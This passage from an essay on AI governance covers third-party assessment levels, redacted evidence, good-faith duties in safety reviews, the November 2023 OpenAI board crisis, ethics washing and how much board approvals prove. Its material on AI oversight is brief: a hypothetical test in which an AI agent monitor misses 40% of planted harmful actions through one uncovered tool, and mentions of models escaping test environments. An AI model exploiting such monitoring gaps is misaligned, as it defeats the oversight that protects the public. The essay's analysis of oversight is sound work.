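| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
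| 2. Moderate | Spend months on one or more systems and on company practices, with internal records and interviews across several departments | Problems in the parts they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
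| 4. Very high | Verify continuously, on the assumption that the company may be trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels depend on technology that does not fully exist, such as tamper-proof records of how a company uses its computers.

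OpenAI's pilots do not match any one level exactly. Apollo has four months, training records and access to researchers, so its review resembles the second level in depth, but it is examining four specific questions rather than the company's practices generally. Transluce's six-week review is closer to the first level, although the safety case documents go somewhat beyond it. METR's work at Anthropic is probably closest to the second. None of them reaches the third, because the developer can still refuse a request.

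The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for assessors' independence, access and transparency. Independence covers the assessor's ties to the developer, including financial ones. Access means the assessor can see enough to support its conclusions, and transparency means it tells readers the terms and limits of its work.

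Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. Its refusal of payment affects independence, OpenAI's right to decline requests affects access, and the ban on publishing results about internal models affects transparency. A shared format would let readers compare Transluce's report with one from another company and see which assessor had more freedom. But a review can meet the minimum without being thorough. An assessor could have no financial conflicts, good access to one small system and full freedom to publish, and still learn almost nothing about the rest of the company.

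### A finding without its evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest real case of heavy redaction. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

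In a simpler hypothetical case, an assessor plants 200 harmful actions among the work of a company's AI agents to test whether the monitoring system catches them. The system misses 80 (40%), and 60 of those went through one internal tool that it does not cover. The assessor concludes that the monitoring is inadequate, and the company redacts the numbers and the tool's name. The public report still includes the conclusion and a note that the redacted evidence was important, but readers cannot see how many actions the system missed or which tool it does not cover.

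The reader still learns that an assessor who saw the evidence thought the monitoring was inadequate. The company could have published a rebuttal if it had a convincing one. The assessor also had little reason to exaggerate, because it probably wants the company to invite it back.

However, she cannot tell how bad the problem is. Covering the one tool might cut the misses from 80 of the 200 actions (40%) to 20 (10%), so the company may need only a quick repair. Without the numbers, she cannot distinguish this from a system that fails everywhere. She also cannot check whether the 200 actions were realistic or whether the assessor's standard was unusually strict.

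She has to rely on the assessor's reputation instead. Suppose she initially saw a 30% chance that the monitoring was inadequate, and she believes this assessor condemns 80% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. The finding should raise her estimate to about 77%. Another reader who also starts at 30%, but thinks the assessor condemns 40% of good systems, should reach only 46%. If the evidence were public, the two could settle their disagreement by examining it.

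Redacting mostly unfavourable evidence is worse than redacting favourable and unfavourable evidence evenly. If an assessor has six pieces of unfavourable evidence and four favourable ones, and the company removes five of the six, the published evidence runs four to one in the company's favour and the assessor's unfavourable conclusion looks careless. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but a company can often find a confidentiality reason to remove an embarrassing detail. The assessor should therefore be free to say whether the missing evidence was favourable or unfavourable. It could also publish a range, such as "The system missed between a third and a half of our tests, mostly through one gap", which would answer most of the reader's questions and give an attacker very little help.

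### Requests that the company refused

When a company refuses an assessor access to evidence, the finished report can still look complete, whereas a redaction at least leaves a visible gap. Transluce will therefore publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

If a report lists an assessor's 12 requests and shows that the company declined three, all for logs from the week of a known incident, readers will be suspicious of any reassuring conclusion about that incident, even if the rest of the report is excellent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors likewise draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disputes. Publishing the list also discourages refusals, because executives have to consider how a refusal will look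 in print.

An assessor may list few refusals only because it asked for little or did not know what existed. Charnock and colleagues suggest a stronger rule, under which developers give evaluators whatever they request unless there is a specific reason to deny it, which the developer must explain to them.

The law that created New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information to it. In 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, had proposed that agencies publish the source code of software they used to make decisions about people, such as where to send police patrols. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which created the task force to recommend how the city should manage such systems.

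In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the task force's members, who included academics, campaigners and city officials. In April 2019 two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told a council hearing that the city had still not given the group information about the systems it used. Officials had cited privacy and security. The two members argued that the group could not make useful recommendations without real examples. The city later described a few systems to the members, but the task force's final report in November 2019 contained general principles and no inventory of the software in use. *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical account edited by Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, made its own recommendations.

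The task force had a public mandate and knowledgeable members, which many company boards lack, yet it could not say which systems most needed attention. The two members' testimony served much the same purpose as a published list of refused requests, but it came eleven months after the work began. A requirement to report refusals monthly would have exposed the problem while there was still time to fix it.

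### Trade secrets, security and the public

Developers have good reasons for secrecy besides the risk of helping attackers. Evaluators on site overhear things outside their brief and could take valuable knowledge with them if they later joined a rival. Charnock and colleagues add that developers may fear an assessor's notes will end up in a lawsuit. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing to be assessed.

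Most of these dangers are reasons to control how information leaves the company, but only some justify keeping findings from the public. Requiring evaluators to use company laptops with limited permissions, logging what they open, and making them wait before working for a competitor reduce the risk of leaks. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work under similar rules. On-site access can be safer than remote testing because the company does not have to send sensitive material or passwords over the internet.

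Security is the strongest reason to withhold details, but usually only temporarily. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles, published by OpenAI in September 2026, that would give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay is sensible if it has a fixed limit, because otherwise a company could postpone an embarrassing report by leaving the repair unfinished.

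Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic says it made its redactions because the evidence could accelerate other developers. This is partly a safety argument, since faster competition might leave everyone less time for precautions. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot separate the two motives. METR's right to say whether a redaction was justified helps because METR knows what was removed and does not share Anthropic's commercial interest.

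Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the findings appear. These might persuade nervous companies to take part but could badly distort the public record. If ten companies commission assessments and the three with bad results withdraw, the public sees only seven favourable reports. Announcing every assessment at the start, as OpenAI did with these four, would at least let readers notice a missing report.

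People outside the company need to know what the assessor examined, what it concluded, how serious the problem is and what it could not see. A developer can nearly always disclose that much without giving away a method of attack or a valuable design. The full evidence should go to someone who can act on it and does not answer to management. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. For the gravest risks, it seems better to also send unredacted reports to a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, because a regulator could compare several developers and would have no part in the decisions under review.

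## What participants owe the process in good faith

A board with a veto, wide access and members in secure positions can still reach a worthless verdict if a participant wants to defeat the review. Participants act in good faith when they serve the review's stated purpose, are candid, and stay open to its outcome.

Participants act in good faith when they examine the evidence, share what is relevant even if it hurts their case, and correct their errors once they notice them. They don't have to agree with one another. A member who reads the whole file and casts the only vote against a release serves the review better than colleagues who approve it unread. They don't have to be neutral either, so a product manager can argue openly for launching her model, provided she also gives the reviewers the evidence against it. Manners are a poor guide to good faith, since a charming manager may be hiding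 a failed test while a rude engineer hands over everything she has. An analyst who misplaces a decimal point and reports a 3% failure rate instead of 30% has made an honest error, but if she notices it the next day and keeps quiet, she is acting in bad faith from then on.

### A list of bad conduct, or a common purpose

Contract law has long required good faith without defining it precisely. The legal scholar Robert Summers argued in *"Good Faith" in General Contract Law and the Sales Provisions of the Uniform Commercial Code* (1968) that it has no general meaning. He called it an "excluder", a phrase that judges use to rule out particular kinds of bad conduct. When people are carrying out a contract, such conduct includes evading the spirit of the deal, slacking off, abusing a power to specify terms, and failing to cooperate with the other side.

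This approach suits a review charter. "Submit every failed test" is easier to enforce than "act with integrity" because it gives the team a clear instruction and the board something to check. But people can invent tricks that nobody listed. Steven Burton's *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform in Good Faith* (1980) offers a principle that covers them. In his view, a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under a contract to take back an opportunity that it gave up by signing. A company that promises review gives up the opportunity to release whatever it likes at any time. If it controls the timetable and sends the file an hour before the deadline, it takes that opportunity back, even if the charter has no rule about late files.

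In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished between seeking understanding and acting strategically. People who seek understanding offer reasons they think others could accept and change their minds when they hear better ones, while people who act strategically try only to get their way. Strategic action can be harmless if it is open, as when two people haggle over a carpet and neither is fooled. It does more damage when disguised as a sincere discussion. For example, a manager might ask a board's advice about a launch he has already decided on, so that he can later say he consulted it.

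Hardly anyone with a bonus or a reputation at stake meets Habermas's standard all the time, and a board cannot see motives. But in *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), the political theorist Jon Elster argued that having to give reasons in public constrains even insincere speakers, an effect he called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". They cannot say "because I would profit", so they appeal to the common good, and then find it awkward to abandon that argument when it stops suiting them. They also have reason to concede something, because an argument that fits their interests too perfectly convinces nobody.

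Suppose a manager argues in March that a model is safe because its filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests. In June the next model's filter blocks only 70%. He may never have cared about the filter, but he can hardly tell the same board that filters don't matter. This constraint works only if someone recorded what he said in March. It also doesn't cover what people leave out. If the board never hears about a failed test, no one is under pressure to explain it, however public the debate. Since people tend to posture in public, a confidential discussion followed by written public reasons probably keeps most of the benefit of public debate.

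A board should therefore write its rules about conduct, as Summers's approach suggests, and leave motives alone unless the conduct makes them obvious.

### Duties by role

Management owes the reviewers candour, enough time, and a real chance of changing its mind. A board can check the last of these by asking the responsible executive to write down, before the review starts, which findings would make her delay the release. She might write that she would delay it if the model escaped its test environment in more than one run in 1,000. If she cannot name any such finding, the board has learned that its review will not affect her decision.

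Project teams owe reviewers complete evidence, including failed tests, abandoned versions and unresolved doubts. Because a team can bury an alarming result in a huge file, the file also needs an index and a short statement of what the team considers the strongest evidence against release.

Board members should prepare, disclose their interests, and be open to either answer. Schuett and colleagues hold that a member with a conflict of interest must abstain from voting. Members can also abstain to avoid a difficult case, and Meta's Oversight Board forbids abstention in content cases.

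Outside assessors owe accuracy about both the results and the limits of their work, and they owe the confidentiality they agreed to. Confidentiality may require an assessor to leave out a failure rate, but it never permits her to write "no significant failures" when she found some. She should let the company correct factual mistakes in her draft, but not her conclusions.

One participant's breach of good faith does not usually release the others from their own duties. A board member who discovers that a manager hid a test can demand to see it, report the matter and distrust the rest of the file. But she must not exaggerate the danger to get even, because the people relying on the board have done nothing wrong.

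### How people defeat a review

Teams can often conceal a fault without lying. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in half of all test runs. If a team does three runs and submits them all, there is a 12.5% chance that all three look clean. If it does ten runs and submits the best three, the chance is about 95%. Each submitted result is genuine, but the board can learn almost nothing from them. The remedy is to log every run automatically, so that reviewers can count them, and to ask the team in writing what it left out, because a false answer is much harder to explain away than an omission.

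False claims that a review took place work because people tend to report approvals by word of mouth. When an executive tells the directors that the safety committee has cleared a product, the directors see no reason to ask the committee, and the committee doesn't know that anyone has cited it. A phone call to the committee would expose the claim, but a register of approvals that only the committee can edit and every director can read would let directors check without calling.

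A team can avoid review by splitting a project into parts that each fall below the review threshold. Suppose a company requires a full review whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than five percentage points. A team could release a 16-point improvement as four updates of four points each without triggering a full review. To catch this, the company should compare each update with the last version the board reviewed, not the last version released.

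A company that chooses its own reviewer can turn honest disagreement between experts into a likely approval. If five assessors each have an independent 30% chance of clearing a doubtful model, the chance that at least one would is about 83%. A company that sounds out all five and hires the most lenient gets a sincere but misleading report. The company should have to disclose everyone it approached, and an assessor can ask about this before accepting the work.

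When a team submits its file late, reviewers must choose between approving something they haven't read and being blamed for the delay. A 400-page file that arrives on Friday evening for a Monday launch may reflect ordinary chaos, but it probably doesn't if the documents' dates show that the team finished them three weeks earlier. According to Schuett and colleagues, Meta's Oversight Board gives its members at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and, except in emergencies, two days' notice of remote ones. A board could apply the same idea to evidence by starting the review period only when the file is complete.

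Reviewers can obstruct too. A member who wants to stop a release but has lost the argument can raise a new objection every time the team answers the last one. An honest reviewer also finds new problems as she learns more, so the number of objections proves little. A better test is to ask her what evidence would satisfy her, then see whether she accepts it when the team provides it. Requiring a very high majority or quorum (the minimum number of members needed for a vote) also lets a few people block every decision. OpenAI's solution is to let leadership decide without its advisory group, which prevents obstruction but also lets leadership bypass justified objections.

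People who leak selectively give outsiders one true fragment of a review to mislead them about the rest. A manager might send a journalist the page on which the board praises a model's privacy protections and withhold the page on its cyber risks. A hostile board member could do the reverse. Marking each copy of a document differently can help trace the source, but it would also frighten people who have a serious danger to report. It is usually better to publish enough of the record for readers to put the fragment in context.

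A company can also use members' names for publicity. Schuett and colleagues point out that "celebrities" lend a board glamour that helps with public relations. That is harmless if the members do the work. It becomes a form of ethics washing when the company mentions its distinguished advisers in an advertisement for a product that they advised against or never saw. Outsiders can rarely detect this, but the members can by comparing the advertisement with their minutes. They should insist on approving any public statement that associates them with a product.

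### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

The allegations behind Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive include three of these violations: concealment, false claims of approval, and a release without the expected review. At the time, the nonprofit's directors oversaw the whole company, and a safety board run jointly with Microsoft reviewed new models before release. The directors depended largely on management to tell them what the safety board had decided.

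The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

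In a 2024 interview transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. She also said in the interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, she said, but after years of this the four directors who dismissed him no longer believed what he told them.

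More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial. Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. Murati had checked with the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

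Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the resulting document ran to 52 pages. In his deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that independent directors had asked him for supporting screenshots. He later signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, and told the court that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

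Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and said "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). OpenAI's main reply relies on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the directors' decision followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, and Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, cited the investigation in response to Toner's interview and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Business Insider reported that Taylor and a fellow director also defended Altman in The Economist.

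WilmerHale's finding about safety is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can lose confidence in what they hear about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The firm also concluded that the directors' public statement, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", accurately gave their reasons. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether those reasons were correct. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley complained that the company had not shared the full report with employees, the press or the public.

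The jury's verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle the question either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, not what Altman told his directors in 2022. Jurors rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

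One reason for caution is that most of the evidence against Altman comes from people who fell out with him. A chief executive also makes thousands of statements a year, and a colleague who collects the worst of them for a year could make a fairly honest person look bad. Altman may also have misunderstood what a lawyer told him. The allegations about approvals are stronger than the general ones because they concern specific facts, such as whether a safety board approved three enhancements, and written records should exist. On the public evidence, it seems more likely than not that Altman gave inaccurate accounts of safety approvals at least twice, though it is less certain that he did so deliberately. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the approvals and the WilmerHale report.

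Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert witness. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he testified that if the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo were proved, a board could not accept a skipped review and a false statement that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. His fee is a reason to examine his argument, but the argument holds up because a safe outcome does not change what the conduct shows about how someone treats safety reviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, draws a sharper distinction between the two acts, finding it "not crazy" to skip the safety board in this case but unacceptable to misreport the lawyers' opinion.

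The directors had duties too. WilmerHale found that they acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. Taylor nevertheless told reporters that the firm had concluded they "acted in good faith", according to the Daily Journal. Toner explained the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had known. That is a reasonable ground for keeping quiet before the vote, but a weaker one for keeping quiet afterwards, when executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

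Mowshowitz thinks the directors stayed silent largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence, and that they did not tell even her why they had dismissed Altman. Their silence left others to explain the dismissal. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". Toner had found the discrepancy over GPT-4's approvals herself, so the directors could perhaps have disclosed it without exposing Murati. Staff would then have had at least one claim they could check before deciding whom to support.

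### Three hard cases

Suppose a board member believes the company should not exist, has said so publicly, and joined the board to limit the damage. She can still act in good faith if she applies the board's criteria to each model and says so when a model meets them. If she votes against forty models in a row regardless of the evidence, her vote carries no more information about any of them than that of a colleague who approves all forty. If she sincerely thinks every one of them was too risky, she should argue openly that the board's threshold is wrong rather than invent technical faults to get the result she wants. The company knew her views when it appointed her, so it cannot later cite them as a reason to ignore a well-supported objection.

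A manager who announces a launch date before the review is finished can weaken the review without hiding anything from the board. Setting a date is not in itself evidence of bad faith, because companies have to book staff and computers in advance, but announcing it makes a delay more expensive. Suppose a serious fault would cause $100 million of harm, and a delay would cost the company $2 million before the announcement and $20 million after it, because customers have made plans. Even a manager who counts harm to strangers as fully as her own losses would delay for a 2% chance of the fault before the announcement, but only for a 20% chance afterwards. She can avoid most of this problem by saying in the announcement that the date depends on the review, and by writing the same condition into customers' contracts. If she deliberately announced a firm date to put pressure on the board, she was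 acting in bad faith.

In the third case, a reviewer discovers the company has hidden a grave danger, and she tells someone outside. She has broken a promise of confidentiality, but the company had asked for that promise to help the review work and then used it to obstruct the review. Schuett and colleagues accept that leaking can sometimes be justified, since they suggest an ethics board might advise a whistleblower on taking information to the press or a government agency.

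A reviewer who leaks confidential information in good faith should be confident that the danger is real and that the people who could fix it will not, or that there is no time to find out. She should disclose only what is needed to prevent the harm, include facts that favour the company, and go to a regulator rather than a journalist if a regulator can act. A reviewer meets this standard if she finds that a model can disable hospital equipment, gets no answer from the directors, and sends the test results to the health authority. She does not meet it if she posts the entire file online, including the method of attack. Even a justified leak may lead other companies to show their own reviewers less. That risk is acceptable when the leak exposes a concealed danger to life, but not when the dispute is over whether a chatbot is too flattering.

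### When bad faith voids a review

Schuett and colleagues note that a vote taken without a quorum may be void or voidable. A void decision never had any effect, while a voidable one stands until someone entitled to challenge it does so. Bad faith can also make a decision void or voidable, depending on whether it could have changed the verdict and whether the reviewers can still recover what they lost.

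| Breach | Effect on the review | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody carried out the review that management reported | Void | A full review, with the product withdrawn or restricted meanwhile if the risk is serious |
| A team hid one failed test, and the board learns of it before release | Voidable | The missing test, a search for others, and a new vote |
| A member hid a financial interest, and the board voted 7–2 for release | Voidable | A new discussion without her, unless she had no influence beyond her vote |
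| The file arrived too late to read | Voidable | More time |
| The company hired the most lenient of five assessors | The report stands as one opinion | A second assessor whom the company does not choose |

In the third case, the board has to ask what the conflicted member told the six others who voted for release. Without her vote, the result would still be 6–2 for release, but those six may have relied on her if she was the board's only expert on cyberattacks.

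The source of the bad faith matters more than the number of false statements. Suppose one manager supplied 40 of the 50 factual claims in a file, and reviewers find that one of his is false. If he made an honest mistake, they can correct it and check any claims that depended on it. If he lied, they have to check the other 39, because they no longer have a reason to take his word. Toner made much the same point about OpenAI when she said that a board cannot function if it distrusts its main source of information about the company. Reviewers then need another source, such as direct access to the staff and records, and perhaps another manager.

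The company should not decide whether a review was void. It would have an incentive to find a small irregularity in every unwelcome verdict, such as a member who once spoke to a journalist, and demand a new review by different people. A reviewer's misconduct can justify a new hearing, but the release should wait until the hearing is over. The release should also wait when management is at fault, since otherwise a company could gain by hiding evidence and launching anyway. If the product is already on sale, the new reviewers can decide only whether to allow further exposure, and the company should tell customers who relied on the first verdict that they no longer can.

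## Telling a working board from an empty one

Suppose a company's review board has approved all 50 models it has seen in two years. The models may all have been safe, or the board may have achieved nothing. It could have failed in at least four ways, and someone who sees only the list of approvals can't tell them apart.

### Four ways to fail

In ethics washing, executives set up a board to win trust or keep regulators away, and never intend to let it constrain them. The members may be sincere and work hard without realising that the company decides on every launch before they meet.

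A captured board may start well and gradually adopt the interests of the company it reviews. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can also happen without favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that regulators also pick up the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. A reviewer who has spent three years meeting likeable engineers may come to share their view that a delayed launch is a failure.

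Almost any lenient decision can look like capture, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The accuser has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry worked to cause the shift. Outsiders could rarely show all of this for an AI board that deliberates in private. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does some good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. For example, a captured board that stops two in ten dangerous releases is still useful, but the public would be better off without it if hospitals relied on its approval and dropped checks of their own that would have caught more.

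Organisations can fall into ritual compliance without scheming or bias. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures because people around them expect it, then keep those structures loosely connected to the daily work. Lauren Edelman applied this idea to American civil rights law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). The law banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do, so many created special offices and written rules as visible signs of compliance. These did not necessarily change who got hired. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar attitude in research, where some people treat ethics approval as a "tick box" exercise.

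A board that acts in good faith but is ineffective has none of these faults. Its members read the files and ask sensible questions, and the company listens to them, but the members lack the time, skill or data to find what is wrong.

| Failure | What went wrong | Evidence that would point to it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics washing | The company never meant to accept constraints | The company decides first and consults afterwards, or cites the board when lobbying against regulation | Powers that the company cannot withdraw |
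| Capture | Reviewers came to share the company's interests | The board now accepts risks it once refused, with no new evidence | Fixed terms, new members and outside checks |
| Ritual compliance | People complete the steps and nobody uses the results | Teams submit nearly identical forms, and plans are the same before and after review | Fewer questions, each tied to a decision |
| Honest ineffectiveness | Reviewers could not find the faults | Plans change after review, but other people later find serious faults that the board missed | Staff, training and better access |

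Misdiagnosing a board's failure can make matters worse. Responding to ethics washing with longer forms can easily produce ritual compliance. Replacing the members of an honest but underqualified board would lose whatever they had learned.

### The European expert group

The best-known accusation of ethics washing concerns a government body. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, published in April 2019. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition covers governments as well as companies.

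Klöver and Fanta describe Metzinger's objections in *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry members pressed to have the term removed, and the final text refers to "tensions" to be weighed. Companies supplied 23 of the group's 52 members, or 26 counting lobby associations, and only four members were experts in ethics. The guidelines were not binding. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, was also disappointed, as he wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

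This is good evidence of industry influence, but weaker evidence that anyone set up the group to prevent regulation. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Industry was also not responsible for all the deletions. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks, which then shrank to a footnote. The European Union later passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition. Its preamble cites the group's guidelines.

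The complaint about delay is better supported. The group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. The interruption gave companies extra months without binding rules, whether or not anyone planned it.

Some critics conclude that ethics boards, or even ethics itself, are a distraction from law and politics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is on the rise but rejects this conclusion, which she calls "ethics bashing". In her view, it rests on three misunderstandings. People equate ethics with the boards and codes that companies set up under its name, treat moral philosophy as an alternative to political organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk. Bietti regards moral philosophy as a method of inquiry that helps people compare policies, including leaving a question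 to a company's board. The critics use it themselves when they argue that a company owed the public more than a powerless panel. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, similarly worries that criticising AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values it embodies.

Bietti defends ethical inquiry rather than any particular board, so a company could not use the argument to defend a board that changes nothing. But the argument suggests that people who discover such a board should try to repair or replace it before they give up on review.

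### How much an approval proves

An approval is evidence that a system is safe only if the board approves a higher share of safe systems than of unsafe ones. Suppose two boards each review 1,000 systems, of which 10% are unsafe. The first board approves 95% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones, while the second approves 98% of both. The first board therefore approves 885 systems, of which 30 (about 3%) are unsafe. The second approves 980, of which 98 (10%) are unsafe, the same share as before the review.

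| | Discriminating board | Indiscriminate board |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved, out of 100 | 30 | 98 |
| Safe systems approved, out of 900 | 855 | 882 |
| Chance that an approved system is unsafe | 30 / 885, or about 3.4% | 98 / 980, or 10% |
| Chance that a refused system is unsafe | 70 / 115, or about 61% | 2 / 20, or 10% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the share of systems that are unsafe, u the share of unsafe systems the board approves, and s the share of safe systems it approves, the chance that an approved system is unsafe is

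pu / (pu + (1 − p)s).

When u and s are equal, they cancel out, leaving p. Approval from the indiscriminate board therefore leaves the risk at 10%, as would approval from a harsh board that rejected half of the safe systems and half of the unsafe ones. The indiscriminate board's 20 refusals are equally uninformative, although the company could cite them as proof of the board's independence.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a board is working, because teams may improve their projects before the board sees them. Suppose engineers have learned what a strict board looks for and fix nearly everything in advance, so that only 10 of 1,000 submissions are unsafe. If the board approves 30% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones, it will approve about 983 submissions, including three unsafe ones, while the indiscriminate board approved 980, including 98 unsafe ones. Approval rates can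 also be high for worse reasons, such as teams keeping their riskiest projects away from the board.

Outsiders rarely know u and s. Estimating them requires comparing the board's verdicts with the truth about many systems. Most research on review has measured something easier, usually whether people changed their plans or documents. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) examined nine earlier reviews of the AI governance literature, found that few described workable mechanisms in detail, and called for more empirical validation.

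### Reviewing research before and after the work

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines AI research proposals for risks to society, which institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States do not normally consider. Researchers describe in writing the risks and how they will reduce them, and faculty from several disciplines respond. The university's AI institute does not release a grant until the review is complete.

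*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 of the teams for further work, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. In a survey of those projects, 58% of respondents thought the panel had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through the process again. An outsider who saw only the 100% approval rate might have missed this and dismissed the process.

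The survey covered 23 of the 35 projects. The published version, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share reporting influence. If everyone who did not respond had seen no influence, the share would fall below 40%. Interviews with 16 researchers provide a stricter test, because the interviewers asked what had changed. Four researchers could name a concrete change, and one of them had changed the project's main research question to focus on privacy. Six others expected some effect later. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline, and that a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

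Even a concrete commitment can be mostly paperwork. One team wanted to build sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain the design's privacy protections in all their papers. That might influence other engineers, but it does not stop an employer from buying a less private version. By contrast, a team building an AI tutor agreed to design it for use with a teacher in the room, which limits what the product can replace.

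The ESR has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Reviewers or researchers had identified a risk of bias in 80% of the AI institute's projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures measure how often people raised concerns, so they can't establish whether the finished systems harmed fewer people.

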